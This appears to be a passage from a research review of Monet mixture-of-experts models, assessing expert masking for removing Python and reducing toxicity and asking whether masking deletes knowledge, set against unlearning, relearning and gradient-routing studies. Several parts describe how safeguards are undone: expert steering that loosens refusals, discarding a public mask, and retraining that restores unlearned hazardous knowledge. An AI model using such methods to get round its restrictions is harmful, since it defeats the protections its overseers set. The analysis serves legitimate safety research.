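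The examples are consistent with two explanations. The model may have lost its knowledge of Python, such as its grammar, built-in functions and the usual ways to write a loop. Or it may have kept much of that knowledge but lost the tendency to continue in Python, so that it starts a shell script or a C program and never switches back. The second explanation is plausible because, as Cassano and colleagues point out, the benchmark's prompts never name the language. The model has to infer it from the syntax of the first line, the comment and the examples in the prompt.

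Kargaran and colleagues' observations of CodeLlama also fit a lost tendency. They converted the model's internal vectors into words at each layer while it translated a loop from Java into Rust. Rust writes a range of numbers with two dots, but at that position the middle layers gave words such as "range" and "until", which belong to English and other programming languages. The model seems to represent the idea in a more general form first and in Rust's notation later.

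The placement of CodeMonet's language experts loosely fits this account. By my calculation, the experts for the six languages make up 25% of all experts in layers 13 to 16 and 38% in the last four layers, 21 to 24. If the last layers turn general ideas into the syntax of one language, masking the Python experts there could stop the model from writing Python without removing what it knows about solving problems in Python.

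A score near zero also doesn't require a complete loss of knowledge. If a solution has 50 tokens and only one choice is right at each step, a model that chooses correctly 99% of the time solves the problem in 61% of attempts, which gives a pass@100 of almost 100%. At 83% accuracy, about one attempt in 11,000 succeeds, and pass@100 falls to about 1%. So a model could still predict most of the tokens in a Python program and fail nearly every problem.

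To separate the two explanations, a researcher could allow the masked model to generate only tokens that keep its program valid Python, so it couldn't switch to a shell script. If the model has lost only the tendency to write Python, it should recover most of its original 31.64% score. If it has lost its knowledge of Python, it will write valid programs that fail the tests.

A test that takes less compute would measure how well the masked model predicts existing Python programs, one token at a time. The model always sees the correct preceding code, so one wrong prediction can't affect later ones. The error should rise mostly at the start of the function, where the model chooses a language, if the model has lost its tendency to write Python, and throughout if it has lost its knowledge of Python. Cassano and colleagues found that prediction error is a poor guide to how well a model writes code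 in different languages, so the test should compare the same model before and after masking, on the same Python files.

Both tests concern what the masked model can do as it stands. Whether a little retraining would bring Python back is a separate question.

### Can an ordinary model lose one language?

Park and colleagues report no comparison with other models for programming languages, and no dense model trained on StarCoderData, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to Monet's design and how much to programming languages being easy to tell apart. Nearly every line of a program shows which language it is in, while a sentence about cells could come from a biology or a health question.

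The closest comparison is Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, who switched off neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary dense model. They first selected neurons with a method designed for natural languages, which looks for neurons that are active in only one or two languages. The results were erratic. These are the scores when the model had three attempts at each problem of a similar benchmark:

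| Neurons switched off | Python score | JavaScript score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| Python | 42.8% | 26.0% |
| JavaScript | 41.4% | 47.1% |

Switching off the "Python" neurons did far more damage to JavaScript than to Python, and switching off the "JavaScript" neurons improved JavaScript. CodeMonet's clean separation of the languages looks impressive by comparison.

But Yin and colleagues then improved the selection by multiplying the size of each neuron's activation by the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the prediction loss. They counted a neuron as specific to a language if this product was at least 1.5 times as high in that language as in any other, a rule much like Monet's. They report that the neurons for all five languages together made up less than 0.7% of the model, yet switching off one language's neurons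 sharply lowered the score in that language and had little effect on the others.

A dense model can therefore also lose one programming language selectively, if researchers choose the neurons by their effect as well as their activity. The two studies differ too much to rank the models, because Llama-3.1-8B is more than five times as large as CodeMonet, and Yin and colleagues also switched off neurons in the attention layers. Their method could improve Monet's selection of experts. Choosing them by both routing score and gradient might exclude JavaScript's web page experts and find the ones the model uses to write functions.

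## Can removing experts make the model less toxic?

Park and colleagues also masked experts to try to stop the 1.4B model from producing toxic text, such as insults, swearing and hate speech. The earlier tests compared subjects or languages with one another, but toxicity is a matter of degree, so the team chose which experts to mask by their correlation with toxicity.

### Choosing experts by correlation

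The team ran the model on toxic prompts and recorded each expert's routing score on each token, along with a toxicity score between 0 and 1. For each expert they then computed the Pearson correlation between the two:

r = Σₜ (gₜ − ḡ)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σₜ (gₜ − ḡ)² × Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² )

Here gₜ is the expert's routing score on token t, sₜ is the toxicity score, and the bars mark averages. The correlation is 1 if the two scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Park and colleagues masked every expert whose correlation was above a threshold, and tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

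These thresholds are low. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other explains, so a correlation of 0.2 explains 4% and one of 0.05 explains 0.25%. Even the four experts that the paper shows as examples explain only 10% to 13% (arithmetic):

| Expert | Label in the paper | Correlation | Where its routing score is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
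| 3,400 | Idiot | 0.354 | "id" in "idiot" and "idiotic", but also in "idolatrous" |
| 183,238 | Damn | 0.354 | "damn", often in praise such as "pretty damn good" |
| 238,952 | Disease | 0.336 | "diseases", "infections" and "cancers" in health advice |
| 151,489 | Censorship | 0.317 | punctuation inside censored swear words |

Almost none of the 21 passages for the "Damn" expert attack a person, so masking it mostly removes a mild form of emphasis. The "Censorship" expert may respond to punctuation inside words in general, since three of its 18 tokens are stray marks in harmless phrases, such as "th! e stars".

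It is hard to explain why the "Disease" expert correlates with toxicity almost as strongly as the "Idiot" expert does. All 20 of its passages are about health, and many appear to come from advertisements for remedies. The expert may also respond to insults that call people a disease. If so, its list of top tokens doesn't show this second use, and masking the expert to reduce toxicity would also affect how the model writes about medicine.

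The rule may also miss experts that are toxic but rarely active. Suppose half the text is toxic, each token takes the score of its text, and an expert is active on one token in 1,000, always in toxic text. Its correlation works out to about 0.03, below even the lowest threshold, so an expert for a single rare slur would stay in the model. To reach 0.35 under the same assumptions, an expert would have to be active on about 11% of all tokens, which is implausible for one tied to "damn". Park and colleagues probably scored tokens in some other way or left out tokens where the expert was inactive, but the paper doesn't explain how a single token gets a toxicity score.

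### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence beginnings that may lead a model to write something toxic. Park and colleagues took 1,200 challenging prompts from it and had the model write 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. They scored the toxicity of the continuations with Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

The benchmark has two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. The last column is the average accuracy on the eight general benchmarks, without examples in the prompt:

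| Threshold | Experts masked | Maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.795 | 0.269 | 92.6% | 47.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.767 | 0.268 | 90.9% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 0.657 | 0.270 | 76.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.05 | 14.4% | 0.552 | 0.256 | 56.4% | 46.7% |

The middle setting, which masked 4.1% of the experts (about 64,000), gave the best result. It lowered maximum toxicity on toxic prompts by 17% and left average accuracy unchanged. Toxicity scores on non-toxic prompts barely changed. Even at the strictest setting, the model wrote at least one toxic continuation for more than half of the toxic prompts.

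Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they can understate the improvement in a typical one. If all toxic prompts were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, a toxicity probability of 92.6% would mean that 9.9% of single continuations are toxic. By the same calculation, the rate is 5.7% after masking 4.1% of the experts and 3.3% after masking 14.4%. These rates are rough because real prompts differ.

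### Results on ToxiGen

ToxiGen was built for research on implicit hate speech, which can demean a group without using a slur. Its 31,000 prompts lead the model to write new sentences. Park and colleagues generated 30 tokens per prompt, always taking the likeliest token, and scored the results with a RoBERTa classifier made for the benchmark:

| Threshold | Experts masked | Score, hateful prompts | Score, neutral prompts | Accuracy | HellaSwag |
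|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.642 | 0.035 | 47.8% | 52.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.643 | 0.033 | 47.8% | 52.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 0.504 | 0.028 | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 0.430 | 0.027 | 45.5% | 48.1% |

Masking the 1.4% of experts most correlated with toxicity had no effect. Masking 5.4% lowered the toxicity score on hateful prompts by 21% and accuracy by half a point. Masking 15% lowered the score by 33% and accuracy by 2.3 points.

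The paper's claim that Monet can reduce toxicity without degrading general performance therefore holds only for moderate masking, and most clearly on RealToxicityPrompts. The strictest settings removed about 7% of the model's above-chance accuracy with one toxicity benchmark and 14% with the other (calculated). The 2.3-point loss is nearly four times the 0.6-point gap between the unmasked model and its dense baseline in the same zero-shot test. At the strictest ToxiGen setting, scores fell on all eight general benchmarks, including drops of 4.8 points on HellaSwag and 4.6 on OpenBookQA.

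### Which text chose the experts?

Park and colleagues don't mention using separate prompts to select the experts and to measure the result. The correlations they show for the four example experts come from RealToxicityPrompts, one of the two benchmarks. At the same threshold of 0.1, the masking ratio is 4.1% for one benchmark and 5.4% for the other, so the team must have computed separate correlations for each, presumably on that benchmark's own text.

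As in the subject test, any overlap would make the effect look larger than it would be on new prompts. The large reductions would probably remain, since each selection uses one threshold rather than a detailed fit to the prompts. An easy check would be to mask the experts chosen on one benchmark and test the model on the other. RealToxicityPrompts is also large enough to split into selection and test sets. The evaluation of *DExperts* (2021), an earlier detoxification method, used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from it.

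If the toxicity scores used to pick the experts came from Perspective, the evaluation also relied on the same classifier as the selection. Any word that Perspective wrongly treats as toxic would then distort both steps. Its expert would be more likely to be picked, and masking that expert would lower the toxicity score without making the text less harmful.

### Toxic words or toxic content?

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt describes a man named Williams who assaulted someone. The original continuation contains a sexual swear word and has a toxicity score of 0.86. With the threshold at 0.2, the model instead writes that Williams "kicked him in the back, and stomped on" the victim, which scores 0.51. The new continuation is at least as violent but doesn't contain the swear word. In another example, a list of insults that ends in an obscenity becomes a list with "a thief, a liar",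 and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.69.

Perspective evidently rated only the continuation, not the prompt, since one completed sentence that opens by swearing at the readers scores just 0.04 at the strictest threshold. A polite continuation that agrees with a hateful prompt could therefore score as harmless.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API and finds weaknesses in it as a measure of toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. This definition covers more than hate but not every kind of harm. Perspective rates text without its context, so it systematically misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it also rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. A model that no longer swears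 but still produces prejudiced text could therefore score well.

Removing words alone can also greatly improve a model's score on a toxicity classifier. *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that stops a model from generating pieces of words on a list of toxic terms. On a model trained on toxic text, the classifier's score fell from 87.6 to zero as the researchers applied more of the list. Park and colleagues would have had to run such a filter on the same prompts to show that masking experts does more than a word filter.

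The ToxiGen result is the best evidence that masking experts does more than remove toxic words, because implicit hate contains fewer obvious ones. But the score could also have dropped because the masked model drifted off the subject, and the paper prints no ToxiGen continuations to check. Human raters could settle this by comparing continuations from before and after masking, judging what they claim about people as well as how they phrase it.

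### Fluency and rival methods

A model can also become less toxic by becoming less coherent, since incoherent text contains fewer effective insults. Park and colleagues don't report how varied the generated text is or how fluent it is, which could be measured by how predictable it is to another language model. Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor substitute because the model doesn't have to write anything. HellaSwag comes closest because it tests continuations, and accuracy on it fell 3.5 points at the strictest setting on RealToxicityPrompts.

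The printed continuations are mostly grammatical, though one contains "shaked him" and another trails off into a remark about how great "it feels" to be something. Five prompts are too few to show how often such flaws occur. *UniDetox* (2025) shows why they matter. A safety instruction placed before the prompt did little to detoxify most of the models tested and sharply reduced the variety of their text.

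The paper again has no control with randomly chosen experts, so general damage to the model could explain some of the reduction.

Park and colleagues also did not compare masking with any other detoxification method, although several were well established. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) used reinforcement learning to train the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to avoid toxic text. Expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.642 to 0.174, and toxicity probability fell from 70% to 4%. These reductions are much larger than Monet's, but the models, the prompts and probably the version of Perspective differ. Masking also has the practical advantage of requiring no further training. A fair test would apply several methods to the same Monet model and compare toxicity at equal accuracy and fluency.

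### Perspective API is about to close

The RealToxicityPrompts test will soon be impossible to repeat in its original form because it relies on a Jigsaw service that is closing. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until 31 December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. As of October 2026, only researchers who already have access can use it.

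Comparisons between toxicity scores from different dates were unreliable even before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained its toxicity classifier without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version and found 49% fewer toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another toxicity benchmark. Monet's 0.795 therefore can't be compared with figures from older papers, but the comparison of its scores before and after removing experts is sound if the team scored everything at about the same time.

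Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts. These scores don't cover new text from a masked model, but they could help researchers find a replacement that scores text similarly. Since the Monet models are public, anyone could then use that replacement to rate new continuations from the original and masked models. This would test the size of the reduction without reproducing the exact figures. The ToxiGen test doesn't depend on Perspective.

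### Steering safety behaviour through experts in other models

Researchers have since used expert selection to change the behaviour of conventional mixture-of-experts models. te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, did so in seven models without retraining them. They first train a small recurrent network to predict from the router's raw scores whether the model will show a certain behaviour, such as refusing a request. They then search for a short list of adjustments to those scores that changes the prediction. When the model runs, it adds the adjustments before it picks its experts, which promotes some and suppresses others. These are the averages over the seven models:

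| Aim | Success before | Success after | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist harmful requests spread over several messages | 52.5% | 83.9% | harmless prompts refused: up by at most 4.3% |
| Write adult content that the model would refuse | 52.6% | 82.0% | harmful answers to unrelated requests: changed by at most 3.4% |
| Take no position on political questions | 31.8% | 75.4% | other questions declined: changed by at most 4.5% |

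The second row shows that the same technique can loosen a model's restrictions as easily as it tightens them. The method also differs from Monet's in two ways that probably help. Its recurrent network accounts for combinations of experts across layers, whereas Monet's correlations are computed for each expert separately. Its search also favours few adjustments, while Park and colleagues masked tens or hundreds of thousands of experts. However, these models were already trained to refuse, so steering only has to bring out that behaviour. The Monet model in the toxicity test had learned only to continue text.

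Choosing experts by simple routing statistics has worked less well. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) identified "safety experts" by the difference in how often the router chose them for harmful and harmless prompts. It compared steering directions derived from these experts with directions from randomly chosen ones, and the safety experts gave significantly better results in only one of the models tested. The experiment steered the model with these directions and didn't mask experts, but its selection rule resembles Monet's, and it included a random control, which the Monet paper lacks.

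Ye and colleagues suggest instead changing only the part of a token's vector that the router uses to choose experts. This could send the token to different experts without altering the rest of its information, though they haven't tested whether it changes a model's behaviour cleanly. Park and colleagues call their selection criteria "basic and minimal" and suggest future research into better ones.

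## Is the knowledge deleted or only switched off?

Masking leaves every weight at the value it had at the end of training, so the masked model is the original model plus a list of experts to ignore. Park and colleagues call this "knowledge unlearning" and write of "resecting" knowledge, a surgical term for cutting something out, but masking removes nothing from the model.

Masking an expert blocks one pairing of pieces, but the pieces still work in other experts. To remove Python from CodeMonet, the team masked 12,518 of the 262,144 experts (4.8%) in the last routing group. A piece is fully disabled only if all 512 of its pairings are masked, so this mask could disable at most 24 of the 1,024 pieces in a layer (calculated from these figures).

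Anyone who has the weights can therefore bring Python back by discarding the list. This matters little if a company runs the model on its own servers, where users can't access the list. Being able to remove the mask could even be useful, since one model could serve some users with it and others without it. But if the weights are public, as Monet's are, the mask doesn't stop anyone who wants the knowledge back.

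### What "removed" can mean

A claim that a model has lost some knowledge can mean any of these:

- **The model no longer shows the knowledge.** It fails exam questions on the subject or can't write the programming language.
- **The knowledge is hard to bring back.** A little further training doesn't restore it.
- **The weights no longer hold the knowledge.** The model is like one that never learned the subject.

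*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes models that "lack the internal mechanisms" for a task from models that merely perform poorly on it. Park and colleagues' masking tests, on exam subjects, programming languages and toxic text, all measure only the model's behavior. No experiment is needed to show that the weights still hold the knowledge, because masking doesn't change them.

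It is an open question how easily fine-tuning could restore the knowledge with the mask in place. If the other experts quickly recover Python, the masked experts probably helped the model access that knowledge but were not the only place it was stored. The answer would also matter to a company that lets customers fine-tune a masked model on its servers.

### Retraining and probing

Researchers test whether removed knowledge can come back by training the model on a little more text and measuring its performance again. If the text covers the removed subject, the model will recover somewhat, since any model can learn from it, so the useful measure is how fast it recovers compared with a model that never saw the subject. If the model recovers after training on text that doesn't contain the answers, the knowledge must have come from its weights.

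*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, sorts retraining text by how closely it relates to the removed subject. For hazardous biology, one set contains general college biology and another contains loosely related text without answers to the test questions. In a different task, the most distant set is meaningless filler text.

Researchers can instead train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the right answer from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new questions that the model gets wrong, the information is still present. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because the model may store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

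*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods mostly changed the dominant directions in the model's internal vectors, which retraining easily restored, and left the minor directions largely unchanged. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, often suppresses knowledge without erasing it.

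### How quickly other models recovered

Most unlearning methods change the weights instead of masking part of the model, but retraining can usually still recover the knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested this on Yi-6B, a language model with about 6 billion parameters, after gradient ascent had lowered its score on the forgotten material from 78.90 to about zero. Adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, five worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision all left the score at 0.03 or below, but a short retraining run raised it to 78.21. Testing a model's behaviour without retraining it can therefore miss knowledge that is still recoverable.

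Two other papers give comparable figures. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) tested gradient ascent and NPO, a variant with a more stable training objective. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted text. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and measured its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology. The papers use different scales, so the last column gives the share of the lost score that came back (arithmetic):

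| Source | Method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* | gradient ascent | 78.90 | about 0 | 78.21 | 99% |
| *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* | gradient ascent | 5.21 | 1.53 | 4.88 | 91% |
| *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* | NPO | 5.21 | 0.98 | 5.01 | 95% |
| Jin and colleagues | RMU | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 87% |

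The rows also differ in the amount and kind of retraining text, so small gaps between them mean little. In the last row, the model was retrained on 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning data, with no attempt to restore the hazardous knowledge.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports the same pattern across hundreds of small experiments, in which retraining typically restored the knowledge at once. The paper hypothesizes that unlearning leaves the harmful circuits dormant, and that further unlearning can't reach them because they receive no training signal. A masked Monet expert is dormant in the same sense, because its pairing has a weight of zero and no training signal passes through it. Its two pieces can still learn through their other pairings.

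Mixture-of-experts models add another way to hide knowledge. *GRIP* (2026) points out that an unlearning method can meet its objective by changing the router to send questions away from the relevant experts, whose weights still contain the knowledge. Monet's masking deliberately bypasses experts in the same way, but with a fixed list instead of a retrained router.

### Reserving parameters for chosen knowledge

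Monet's experts specialise on their own, and researchers look for the relevant ones afterwards. In training-time localisation, researchers first choose which knowledge they may want to remove, reserve some parameters for it, and control training so that the knowledge collects there. Cloud and colleagues introduced the basic technique, gradient routing, which blocks or reduces the training signal to chosen parts of the network, depending on the text.

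Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined it and trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. In each block they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden neurons for biology. Training followed three rules:

1. On articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
2. On a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
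3. On all remaining articles, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero for good. They then retrained the model on a mixture that was half biology, and counted how much biology text it needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million |
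| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million |
| Reserved weights set to zero | 92 million |

By this measure, removing the reserved weights worked as well as never showing the model the articles. This is much stronger evidence of deletion than a low test score. But the model is small, and the team measured its prediction loss, not whether it could answer biology questions.

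The method also works when some labels are missing. In a separate experiment on stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, in which the reserved neurons become good at a subject and unlabelled text on that subject then uses them too, so the rest of the network learns less of it.

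Absorption may explain why *DEMix Layers*, which gives each source of text its own expert, did worse in Cloud and colleagues' comparison. Switching off its expert for the unwanted stories removed the knowledge only when all of those stories had labels. DEMix runs one expert per layer at a time, so the reserved expert can't help with unlabelled text or absorb what the model learns from it.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each feedforward layer for every sensitive subject. In an 800-million-parameter model, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialised code, the programming language Lisp. In a retraining test with 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, models with a module removed resisted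 relearning the subject about as well as models trained without that subject's text, and much better than models after conventional unlearning. The gap between removed and retained abilities also widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues caution that with much more retraining text, even a model that never saw the subject would partly acquire it.

All these methods require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues adapted the approach to mixture-of-experts models that are already trained, with a method called REX. They copy the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and train the copies on hazardous text only. The original experts train on general text without access to the copies, so the hazardous knowledge in them fades. They then delete the copies and run a light RMU step to clean up what remains. The Qwen model's score on hazardous biology fell from 83.2%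 to 32.4%. The same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning raised it only to 42.8%, recovering 10.4 of the 50.8 points lost, or about 20%.

As Jin and colleagues describe the procedure, that figure comes from fine-tuning the model with the extra experts attached, after which the developer deletes them. It therefore shows that a developer can keep training the model without bringing the knowledge back. Someone who downloads the public version would be retraining a model without those experts, which is a different and probably harder test.

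### What each approach gains

Monet's advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance which subjects to separate. After one training run without subject labels, Park and colleagues found experts for 14 academic areas, and they could have searched for others. Labels are an obstacle for methods that reserve parameters for particular subjects. *EMO* (2026) argues that predefined domains can be ambiguous, are difficult to label across all the training text and introduce human biases. As a compromise, its router picks a pool of experts for each document, and all the document's tokens must choose from that pool. Groups of experts can then specialise by subject without labels.

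If a method reserves weights for one subject, a developer can leave those weights out of the published file. Monet has no such weights, because each piece also serves experts that have nothing to do with the subject. Finding the right parts after training is also difficult. Cloud and colleagues cite evidence that models relearn a concept very quickly after researchers prune the neurons tied to it, and suggest that the pruning may have missed part of the mechanism. Monet's selection rule could miss parts too, and masking leaves the attention layers untouched.

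The two approaches might be compatible. A future Monet could reserve, say, 16 pieces of each kind for one subject and restrict what those pieces learn, as Shilov and colleagues do. Deleting all 32 pieces would remove 16,128 of the layer's 262,144 experts (512² − 496²), and no remaining expert would contain a reserved piece. However, someone would again have to choose the subject before training.

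### A retraining test for Monet

Park and colleagues have released all the models needed for a retraining test. CodeMonet is the best candidate, because it lost nearly all its ability to write Python, which leaves plenty of room for a recovery. The academic subjects lost only a few points each, so a recovery there would be hard to distinguish from noise. The test could run as follows:

1. **Reproduce the removal.** Choose the Python experts on one set of files, following the published rule, and check on other files that the ability disappears.
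2. **Retrain with the mask in place.** Train separate copies on Python files, on files in other programming languages and on English prose without code. Measure after half a million tokens, the budget that Roland and colleagues used, and again after 13 million and 92 million, to compare with Shilov and colleagues.
3. **Vary what can change.** In one version all weights learn. In another the routing keys stay frozen, as they did when Park and colleagues tuned the chat model. In a third only the keys learn, so most of any recovery must come from sending Python text through unmasked pairings of the old pieces.
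4. **Add controls.** Retrain the unmasked model on the same text, and a copy with randomly chosen experts masked that carry the same total routing weight.
5. **Measure prediction loss as well as working programs.** Loss on unseen Python files would show a gradual recovery that the programming benchmark misses.

The ideal comparison is a CodeMonet trained without Python, but that would take another 100 billion tokens of training. A rough substitute is to measure how much text the released model needs to learn a language missing from its training data. If the masked model regains Python with far less text than that, or after training only on English, the mask only switched the knowledge off. If it needs about as much, the mask did something closer to deletion. A quick recovery seems more likely, because the pieces still contain what they learned from Python.

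The masked layer needs more memory than the normal one, but less than Park and colleagues' method does. Every term in the layer's formula depends only on an expert's total score, so the software can add up the scores from the eight heads before it applies the mask. This leaves one grid of 262,144 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a 512-token text takes about 0.27 gigabytes per routing group. Park and colleagues tuned the 1.4B chat model on a single graphics card, so most university groups should be able to do the smaller retraining runs. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a retraining or probing test of a masked Monet model.
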